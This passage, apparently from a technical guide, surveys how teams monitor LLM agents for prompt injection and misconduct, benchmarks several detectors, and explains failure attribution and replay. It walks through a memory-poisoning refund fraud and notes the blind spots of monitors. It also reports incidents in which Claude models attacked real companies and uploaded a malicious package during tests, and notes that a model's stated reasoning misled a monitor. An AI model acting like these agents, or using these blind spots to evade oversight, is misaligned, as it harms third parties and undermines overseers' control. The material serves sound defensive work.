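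A blocking check has to decide within seconds, before the run is finished, and each false alarm holds up a genuine customer. Blocking is therefore easiest to justify where false alarms are quick and easy to clear. If the shop holds a payment to a new account until the customer confirms it, an honest customer loses a minute and no employee has to review the case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers, and a team whose agents can do irreversible harm will usually need both.

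### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Output | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The fields of one tool call, or of several in order | Match or no match | Almost nothing per check | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Statistical model of tool-call sequences | Numbers computed from the calls, arguments and results | A score for the run, sometimes a label for each step | Little to run, but it needs labeled examples | Attacks unlike the training examples |
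| Provenance graph | Links between each piece of data and its source | The path from a source to an action | Little computing, but thorough recording | Harm that uses only permitted sources |
| Language model reading the trace | The task, the recorded steps and written instructions | A verdict with an explanation | Seconds and thousands of tokens per check | False statements that sound right, and anything missing from the trace |

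A fixed rule can match a single call, such as any payment above 500 euros, or a sequence, such as an outsider's email followed by a change to a payout account. The second rule would have flagged Monday's run, when the orchestrator saved the fraudster's account number. Rules are fast enough to run before every tool call, and anyone can see why a rule matched.

A provenance graph would be more useful on Friday because it would connect the payment to the memory entry, and the entry to an email from an unverified sender. A simple policy could then refuse the payment. Wang, Zou and colleagues explain in *AgentWatcher* (2026) that a defence called CaMeL enforces policies of this kind, such as requiring an email's recipients to come from the user. They also point out that such a policy misses an attack in which an assistant is made to add a phishing advertisement to an email the user requested,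 because the recipient is still correct.

### Statistical models of tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) compared eight statistical methods for telling attacked sessions from harmless ones. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak represented each session as a graph with one node per tool call. Links join consecutive calls, and also join a call to a later one whose arguments repeat text from the earlier tool's reply.

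Each method received either metadata or content. The metadata was the tool's name, the length of its reply and a short code computed from the arguments. The content was the arguments and replies themselves, which a small language model converted into lists of numbers so that similar texts had similar numbers.

Zavrak's main measure is the chance that a random attacked session gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. With metadata alone, the graph-based methods reached about 0.64. With content, the eight methods reached between 0.89 and 0.975. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did best without using the graph. It caught 92.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless sessions.

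Tracing software that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults leaves out arguments and results, so a team that keeps those defaults would have something close to the weaker kind of input. A team that can't inspect content for privacy reasons has the same problem.

The weak result for graphs doesn't settle whether provenance helps detection, because Zavrak's links stay within one session, don't record whether a source is trustworthy, and leave out replies longer than 1,000 characters. In the refund case, a monitor would need to follow a labeled source from one session to another.

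In one test, a graph-based model caught 37% of attacks that changed only an argument, compared with 87% of those that changed both the arguments and the replies. The refund fraud involves a single wrong account number, so it is the harder case. The conversion also used only the first 512 characters of each text, so a sentence at the end of a long email would not have affected the score.

The harmless sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked ones came from a single model, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found no sign of this in the metadata but couldn't rule it out for the content.

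Zavrak's detector gives a verdict on a whole session after it ends. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a small model that also labels each step as harmless, as the entry point of the injected instruction, as hijacked, or as an attack the agent resisted. An investigator can use those labels to tell which source to distrust and which actions to reverse. The model converts each step into numbers and adds four facts about whether the action involved addresses outside the user's known contacts. It has fewer than two million parameters, far fewer than a language model that could do the same job.

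In 1,722 test runs, DriftNet detected 763 of 775 successful attacks and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of them. It flagged 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs and 2.9% of the harmless runs in Pinjari and Saint-Germain's data set that were designed to look suspicious, such as those containing a real security warning. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an attack.

A simpler detector based on keywords and outside addresses caught 90% of the runs in which every step after the injection served the attacker, but only 17% of those in which the agent waited several steps before acting on the injected instruction. DriftNet caught 93% of these delayed attacks. Reading the steps in order therefore seems to help most with delayed attacks, though all of these happened within a single run of at most 11 steps.

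DriftNet made few mistakes, but it made most of them with high confidence. It gave 11 of the 12 missed attacks an attack probability below 0.12, and 12 of the 14 false alarms a probability above 0.99. Changing the alert threshold would therefore barely help, and a team that sorted alerts by score would find some false alarms at the top.

### Language models that read the trace

A language model can compare an action with the task, the company's policy and the earlier conversation. Checking every action this way is expensive, so *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used fixed rules to choose which actions the model checks.

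In their October 2026 design, rules inspect each pending action together with the steps before it. If a rule matches, an auditing model reads the task and the recent trace and calls the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run, and the system can then block the action and stop the agent. Another language model improves the rules and the auditor's instructions over several rounds. It keeps a revision only if the revision raises

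$$J = \text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate} - 0.1 \times \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{tokens used at the start}}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a collection of workplace tasks in which agents sometimes cause harm because someone asks them to and sometimes through carelessness. The test set had 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones.

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
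|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Initial rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Improved rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The improved version used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, but missed more of the harmful runs. Auditing every action caught ten that it missed. In five of those, no rule had selected the decisive action for auditing. Two of these five actions were clicks in a web browser. The log recorded the button's number instead of its label, so neither a rule nor a person could have told what the agent had clicked. Recording the label would fix that without any change to the monitor.

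The detection rates also depend on how a team counts refusals. The auditing model's supplier sometimes refused to process a trace, apparently because of the harmful material in it. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the improved version's 59 detections were based only on a refusal. Without refusals, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. Sending a refused trace to a person is sensible, but a team measuring its monitor should count refusals separately.

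Language-model monitors also overlook short instructions in long texts. Wang, Zou and colleagues built AgentWatcher to address this weakness. It uses attention, the weights a language model gives to different parts of its input, to estimate which passages most influenced the agent's proposed action. It then passes about 600 tokens of the selected text to a monitoring model, along with the user's task, the action and written rules about what counts as prompt injection. The monitor gives its reasons and quotes the suspected instruction. When the agent's own model is closed, AgentWatcher has to estimate the influence from another model's attention.

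On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks from 22% to at most 1%. The agent's usefulness when not under attack fell only from 73% to 71%. Selecting passages for the monitor to read contributed little to that result, since the monitor did just as well on AgentDojo when it read everything. Selection made more difference on some of the long documents. In a test with computer code, direct attacks succeeded 3% of the time with selection and 10% without it.

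Each check took 8.2 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. The whole refund run lasted 14.6 seconds, so checking all three of its tool calls would almost triple the customer's wait. At a million runs a day, even one check per run would keep about 95 such processors busy around the clock. Wang, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend checking only risky actions. The shop would check payments and changes to stored account numbers, but not return lookups.

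The monitor could still miss the refund fraud. AgentWatcher might well identify the memory entry as the text that led to Friday's payment, but the entry looks like an ordinary customer preference unless it includes its source.

### Results on unfamiliar data

Zavrak's scores would have been much higher if the runs had been divided at random into training and test sets, a common mistake that puts runs of the same task in both. Each task uses its own set of tools, so a detector can learn which tasks had many attacked runs without learning anything about attacks. Detection from metadata scored 0.898 with a random split but 0.640 on tasks absent from training. Detection from content scored 0.992 and 0.891. A team that trains a detector on its own traces should hold back whole types of task for testing, and preferably the most recent weeks as well.

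Zhang and colleagues' results varied too, though not in the expected direction.

| Part of the data | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used to improve the rules (80 runs) | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Validation (74 runs) | 78.0% | 24.2% |
| Test, all tasks new (149 runs) | 72.8% | 5.9% |

Detection fell on new data, as expected. But the false positive rate was highest in validation, even though most of the tasks there had also appeared in the first part. Some safe runs in validation were repeatedly judged suspicious. The samples are also small, with 8 of 33 safe runs flagged in validation and 4 of 68 in the test. The test result is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 14%, which is too wide a range for planning how many people to hire.

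DriftNet's tests used new tasks, but a single language model wrote all the runs, and the same fictional users appeared in training and testing. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a program given only the fictional user for each run could classify 86.9% of the runs correctly, compared with 55% for giving the same answer every time. That pattern may explain some of DriftNet's success in spotting attacked runs, but not its success in finding the exact step, because the user is the same throughout a run. Nobody has yet reported how well DriftNet works on real traffic or against an attacker who knows about it.

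AgentWatcher also performed worse on less familiar material. On AgentDyn, which includes helpful outside instructions, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its ordinary tasks. Those tasks are longer than AgentDojo's, so the monitor may not have caused all the failures. But Wang, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that helpful instructions can be hard to distinguish from malicious ones.

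*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) reports the highest false positive rate in this literature, 66.7%. Its detector was a language model trained on 80,851 examples, 43% of them synthetic. The test had only 30 traces, and the detector labeled 10 of the 15 harmless ones malicious. With so few traces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Zavrak cites the figure correctly but wrongly lists the detector as a decision-tree method.

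The detector called 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious and the other five suspicious. It called nine of the 15 real attacks malicious and the other six suspicious. It therefore flagged harmless runs slightly more often than attacks if only "malicious" counts as an alert, and flagged all 30 traces if "suspicious" counts too. The same model had answered 74% of multiple-choice questions about security correctly, so a quiz score is a poor guide to whether a model can monitor traces.

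Del Rosario attributes the failure to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat several actions in a row as a sign of malicious activity, and it classified creating and emailing a routine report as data theft. A longer prompt, which explained that most business activity is harmless and gave examples, changed none of the totals. AgentWatcher's tests are consistent with this explanation. When a language model wrote rules from examples, usefulness on AgentDojo fell to 65% if the rules described only attacks but stayed at 71% if they also described harmless text. Anyone building a monitor needs a large and varied collection of harmless runs, which a company with live traffic already has.

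### Ten attacks in a million runs

Suppose a company handles a million runs a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09\%$$

Reviewing every alert, at five minutes each, would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. They would soon start dismissing alerts at a glance, including the nine that matter.

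This is the base-rate problem, which arises whenever a test looks for something rare. The published detectors would all have this problem. The last column shows how many false alarms each would raise in a million harmless runs if its false positive rate stayed the same. Each rate comes from a different data set, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Detector | Attacks or harmful runs detected | False positive rate | False alerts per million harmless runs |
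|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | 98.5% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, improved version | 72.8% | 5.9% | 59,000 |
| Zavrak, XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% | 71,000 |
| Del Rosario | 60.0% | 66.7% | 667,000 |

Almost half of DriftNet's test runs were attacks, which is why 98% of its alerts in testing were correct. In the company's traffic, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct. The formula that Zhang and colleagues used to improve their rules has a similar limitation because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false positives. That is reasonable when half the runs are harmful. In the company's traffic, a one-point increase in detection would catch one more attack every ten days, while a one-point increase in false positives would add 10,000 false alerts a day.

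A second stage of review can make the workload manageable. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor examines only the alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 0.1% of the false ones. One person could review the remaining alerts, about 8 true and 10 false, in an hour and a half.

That result assumes the two stages make their mistakes independently, which they often don't. Suppose two banks merge, and 200 customers give the shop new account numbers on the same day. The first monitor flags all 200 refunds because the accounts are new, and the second passes them all on for the same reason. The reviewer gets about 210 false alerts alongside the 8 true ones. Two language models that read the same trace are especially likely to make the same mistakes. It helps if the second stage uses different evidence, such as a record that the customer confirmed the change while signed in. The team should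 also measure the second stage on alerts from the first, because its error rate on ordinary runs will be misleadingly low.

The first stage limits what the system can find, because no later stage examines the attacks it misses. It should therefore use little compute and flag activity even on weak evidence, leaving later stages to apply stricter criteria. In the example, the company misses one attack at the first stage and one more at the second.

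A team can easily measure its false positive rate in live traffic, where nearly every run is harmless and so nearly every alert is false. Measuring it in advance is hard because showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, and none of the tests above had even 1,000. Detection rates are harder to measure in live traffic than in advance. If 10 runs in a million are attacks, a random sample of unflagged runs will almost never contain one, so the team has to plant simulated attacks in its traffic and count how many reach a reviewer.

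### Anthropic's two searches of old transcripts

After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed it, because the transcript wasn't among those reviewed. A team can guard against this by listing its runs from billing or access records and checking that a person or program has examined a transcript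 of each one.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

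Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The same outside partner had also built all the tests, so the four incidents had much in common, and a different kind might be harder to find. And because the search starts from signs of internet access, it would miss an agent that misused a company's internal files without going online. To catch that, the first stage would have to look for other signs.

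Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have stopped the incidents if they had been running. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. A few known cases can't establish a detection rate, but replaying them is an easy way to find a monitor that clearly fails. A model's stated reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. This happened with one incident when Anthropic tested its new monitors that review activity afterward.

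### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it monitors the agents its staff use. The system it described in March 2026 reviewed coding sessions after they ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agent's tool calls and internal reasoning, looked for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

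IT Brief UK reports that the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 conversations triggered the middle level, many of them deliberate tests by staff. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully, which suggests that monitoring can be workable even when real incidents are rare.

The published figures give less information about what the system missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others they hadn't. But employees can report only what they notice, and the most obvious misconduct is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Planted attacks would be a harder test. OpenAI now lists three checks on the system: tests on recorded incidents, tests on simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic.

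OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Monitoring whole runs matters because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even though each step may look acceptable. For example, an agent might read a customer list for one purpose and later send an email for another.

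By October the system had several layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The lowest is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers inside the model while it works. The layers above are, in order, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and people. The system is meant to let staff intervene before an incident gets worse. The March version didn't allow this because it ran only after a session ended. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman examined the July version, including how much of the agents' activity it covered, and found several new vulnerabilities.

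Coverage also affects what OpenAI can conclude about its models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three sources of evidence about how well the models behave: fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Misconduct in unmonitored activity raises no alerts, so the model looks better behaved than it is.

A company that rents a closed model can't copy the activation probes, because only whoever runs the model can read its activations, but it can copy most of the rest. The shop could start with rules for payments and account changes, have a language model review the flagged cases, and send the few that remain to an employee with the trace and the memory entry attached.

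## Debugging: finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

An employee who receives a flagged payment can see which tool call looks wrong, but that call may only have carried out a mistake another agent made much earlier. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, where a step is one action by one agent. Debugging also includes testing the diagnosis, because it is easy to find a plausible but wrong explanation in a long trace.

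### The first mistake and the decisive step

Researchers call the step they are looking for the decisive step, but they don't all define it the same way. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a step is decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

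$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

They also consider each agent's duties. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it.

Suppose three agents write a market report. In step 4, a research agent gives a false sales figure. In step 5, a writer builds an argument on it. In step 6, a checker that is supposed to compare figures with their sources approves the draft. Step 4 contains the first mistake and is also the decisive step under the counterfactual definition, since a correct figure there would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose step 6, because that is where the checker missed the last chance to catch the error.

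If the agent in step 6 had only been asked to correct the spelling, step 4 would count as the cause under both definitions. The cause is harder to identify when the checker was responsible for catching the mistake but never received the sources. Its approval is still the missed check, but the handoff is what needs fixing. An incident report should name both the first mistake and the check that missed it, since the team may need to fix both.

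A step isn't faulty just because changing it would have prevented the harm. If the policy agent had refused Friday's refund, the fraudster would have received nothing, but the refund was due, so approving it was correct. MemTrace, the method for tracing memory errors, handles this by requiring the operation to be faulty as well as decisive.

"Inevitable" can't be taken literally either, because a model's outputs vary and a run can nearly always still succeed by luck. A team can instead estimate how often reruns succeed from each point. If 80% succeed from before step 4, 60% from after it, and 5% from after step 6, the missed check at step 6 lowered the chance of success more than the false figure at step 4.

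Some failures have no decisive step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 long runs in software engineering, computer use and science. It found that in about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. A tool that always identifies one step as the cause will mislead its users in such cases.

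Where there is a first mistake, the most visible error is often only a consequence of it. In the software engineering runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of those actions were fresh errors. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so someone who reads only the end of a trace will often miss the error.

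### Kinds of failure

MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by kind, not by where they occur. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAST is based on 1,642 traces labeled by people and a language model. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) lists MAST's three categories, which the refund service can illustrate.

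| MAST category | Example in a refund service | Where to look for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | Nobody told the orchestrator that a new bank account needs confirmation | Instructions, roles and permissions |
| Misalignment between agents | The policy agent leaves out a reason code that the payments agent needs | Handoffs and message formats |
| Task verification problems | The orchestrator tells the customer that the money has arrived without checking | Checks on intermediate and final results |

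A failure can fit more than one category. The refund fraud is both a specification issue, because nobody had told the orchestrator to confirm the account, and a verification problem, because no agent checked. None of the categories distinguishes an attack from an ordinary fault, so a security team has to record separately whether a failure was an attack.

Agents that interact with the outside world cause failures most often. In the runs that Chen and colleagues collected, agents that browsed the web or edited code caused about half the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29%, and their mistakes often had no visible effect until much later.

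### How often models find the right step

The standard test in 2025 was Who&When, a benchmark by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes it as a set of 184 failed runs, 126 from a system called CaptainAgent and 58 from Magentic-One. People labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Chen and colleagues cite early results in which a model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases, but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. On the CaptainAgent runs, guessing a step at random would be right about 12% of the time.

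The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore records the full input to every model call and includes the software needed to rerun the system. They ran three systems, CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent, 380 times and kept the 220 failures.

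Experts first labeled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled the uncertain cases together. Because the experts sometimes disagreed, a model that disagrees with the final label is not always clearly wrong.

The results below are averages over the three systems. In each case the method also had the correct answer to the task.

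| Method | How it reads the trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | A model reads the whole trace | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | A model reads one step after another | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | A model repeatedly chooses which half contains the error | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Static agent | An agent searches the trace with tools | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Dynamic agent | The same agent also reruns the system from suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

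Replay raised step accuracy by three points, a net gain of six runs out of 220. That is encouraging but too small to show how much replay helps. Without the correct answer, which a company often lacks when it starts to investigate, the dynamic agent found the right step in only 27.6% of cases.

Hiding information lowered accuracy more. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from the trace, the static agent's step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%, and to 17% when they also removed the description of the system. Agent accuracy fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%, probably because an agent's role is often clear from what it writes. OpenTelemetry's default settings record even less than these reduced traces contained.

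Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Most of the system's decisive steps came early.

Newer models find the step that caused a failure more often. *AgenTracer* (2025), whose system is not the AgentTracer discussed below, reports that GPT-4.1 found the right step in 29.5% of Who&When's automatically generated runs when it was given the correct answer. On the same part of the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues measured 45.2% for GPT-5.5, and between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated tests of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. These models received only the agents' outputs, cut to 1,500 characters per step, so fuller traces might raise the figures.

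The first mistake is still hard to find in longer runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on this task with runs of up to 200 steps. The best result was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. Scout, a small model they trained for the task, did better than the much larger general models, so a company with many labeled failures may gain more from training a specialized model than from paying for a larger general one.

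High scores on artificial failures may not show that a method can diagnose errors. The Who&When Pro benchmark has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives strong evidence of which step caused the failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, no reasoning appears after the inserted error, so a program that simply picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

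The best models are wrong about half the time, so the step a model names is only a possible cause. Asking the model for several candidates in order of likelihood is more useful, and the team can then test them one at a time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores models on such rankings, including steps that only some annotators considered responsible.

### Replay and fault injection

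A team replays a run by restarting it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the next step depends on. For a single model call, the full prompt, the settings and the exact model version are enough. For several steps, the team also needs the session state, memory, files and databases as they were at the checkpoint.

If the software plays back the model's recorded outputs, the run unfolds as it did before, which helps the team find faults in the harness, such as dropping a message while shortening the history. To learn whether the agent would make the same choice again, the team has to call the model again many times. Once a new run departs from the old one, the recorded tool results no longer apply, so the team needs either an isolated copy of the tools or software that imitates them. The payment tool must be an imitation, because a real one could pay the fraudster a second time.

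A replay can test an explanation if the team changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a team suspects that a sentence in a supplier's email leads an agent to skip a check. The agent skips the check in 14 of 20 reruns with the sentence and in 9 of 20 without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. With *n* reruns of each version and observed rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate 95% margin of error is

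$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

or 30 points here, so the sentence may have had no effect. If the rates stayed the same over 100 reruns of each version, the margin would be 13 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Removing a sentence also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the output. A good control replaces the suspect sentence with a harmless one of similar length. The team should also decide what counts as skipping the check before running the test, so that the results don't influence the definition.

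Removing one cause has no visible effect if another is enough to produce the same failure. If the false account is in both Monday's memory entry and Friday's note about a successful refund, deleting either one alone may change nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure. The team has to test the system with each one deleted separately, then with both deleted.

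With fault injection, engineers work from cause to effect by introducing a known fault and observing how it affects the rest of the system. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make a tool call return a malformed result, or imitate a network error. It records each injected fault on the affected span, so that engineers can compare the faulty trace with a normal one.

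They tested only delays. On 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task and condition, they added one second to either the first model call or a handoff, and measured

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{extra running time}}{\text{injected delay}}$$

In a simple system with two agents, a delay in the model call slowed the run by a mean of 1.05 times the delay, and a delay in the handoff slowed it by a mean of 1.30 times. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents write software together, the means were 48.1 and 59.2, and the medians were 13.9 and 6.6.

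Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev figures as a small delay cascading through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce them. If two undisturbed runs differ by a minute, dividing that minute by a one-second delay gives an amplification of 60. The delayed handoff had the higher mean but the lower median, so a few very long runs probably account for its higher mean. Comparing undisturbed runs with one another would show how much of the effect is noise.

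For a refund service, dropping a message would be a more useful test than delaying one. If the payments agent issues a refund without receiving the policy agent's approval, the team has found a serious fault before a customer or an attacker does.

### How Anthropic tested its explanations

After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic used replay to find out why. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model had written that the company was real. It might have proceeded anyway because it hadn't taken that fact seriously or because it thought the exercise authorised the attack.

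Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript, changed one piece of evidence, and had a language model classify what Opus 4.7 did next. Anthropic calls this resampling.

| Change to the transcript | Any action against the company | Changes to data, attempts to bypass login, or scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
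| A notice from the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The results favor authorisation as the explanation. The notice, which gave evidence that the attack was not permitted, reduced the rate of action by 46 points. The domain record, which added evidence that the company was real, reduced it by 2 points. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If that is the number, the margins of error are 18 points for the notice and 19 for the domain record, so the domain record could still have had a moderate effect.

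Resampling also led Anthropic to revise its account of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of a simulation. It based that explanation on the models' written reasoning and now says it should have avoided such strong claims.

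Weakening Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation did not make the upload less likely, which suggests that the belief had not driven it. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs of the real internet raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package.

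A further experiment suggests instead that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came last in the prompt, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, the model did not stop in any rerun. A team with a similar agent could therefore repeat a limit just before each risky action, as well as after the software compacts the history.

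A single transcript can also make a model look more careful than it is. In another incident, an internal research model recognised that it had broken into a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns.

Asking the agent to explain itself was less reliable. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Asked next who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

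Each rerun begins with a transcript in which the model has already behaved badly, and the model may simply continue that behavior. In longer reruns, another Claude model imitates the tools, and language models grade the results. For these reasons, Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Tracing an attack to its source

An investigator who suspects prompt injection has to find the text that redirected the agent and every action that followed from it. This is harder than finding one decisive step because a hijacked agent often continues the user's task, mixing harmful calls with legitimate ones. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent uploading a software release. A web page leads it to register an attacker's access key and later to clear its working memory. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory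 may leave the attacker's key in place.

AgentTracer starts from one suspicious tool call and works backward:

1. It finds the user request that came just before the call and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and works out which document or result led to each tool call. The software turns these links into a graph.
3. It derives from the request what the user authorised, with the help of a prepared list of the supporting steps that each type of task normally needs.
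4. It marks calls whose action, target or conditions fall outside that authorisation, and follows the marked calls back to where they began. If they began with outside content, it reports that content as the source of the injection.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks mixed in with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94% of cases, it found the log line where the malicious text entered. On average, it recovered about 90% of the calls in each attack, and about 94% of the calls it listed belonged to the attack.

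In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, all the methods used the same language model. AgentTracer located the entry point in 94% of the attacks, the best earlier tracing method in 76%, and Codex, working directly from the log, in 70%. Only 51% of the calls that Codex listed were part of the attack, so a team that reversed all of them would have undone a lot of legitimate work.

These tests provide little evidence about false accusations. In 100 runs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 3.5% of the legitimate links in its graphs, but Yao and colleagues didn't apply the final tracing step to those runs. The method also depends on recorded reasoning, which some suppliers don't provide and which may not match what led to the action.

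*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter method that uses no language model. It converts events from five agent frameworks into a common format and matches each tool call to its result by an identifier. It then selects the last completed action with an outside effect, follows only recorded links back from it, and applies rules that the team wrote before the run. Two events close together in time, or the same text in two places, don't count as a link. If the evidence needed is missing, AgentTriage gives no diagnosis.

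Anyone with the same records and rules can reproduce AgentTriage's diagnosis exactly, usually in 6 to 12 milliseconds of computing time. In 120 cases that people had labeled, AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right, including the supporting evidence, 85.8% of the time. A language model given the same records and output format was right 68.3% of the time. The records did not support 3.6% of AgentTriage's individual claims.

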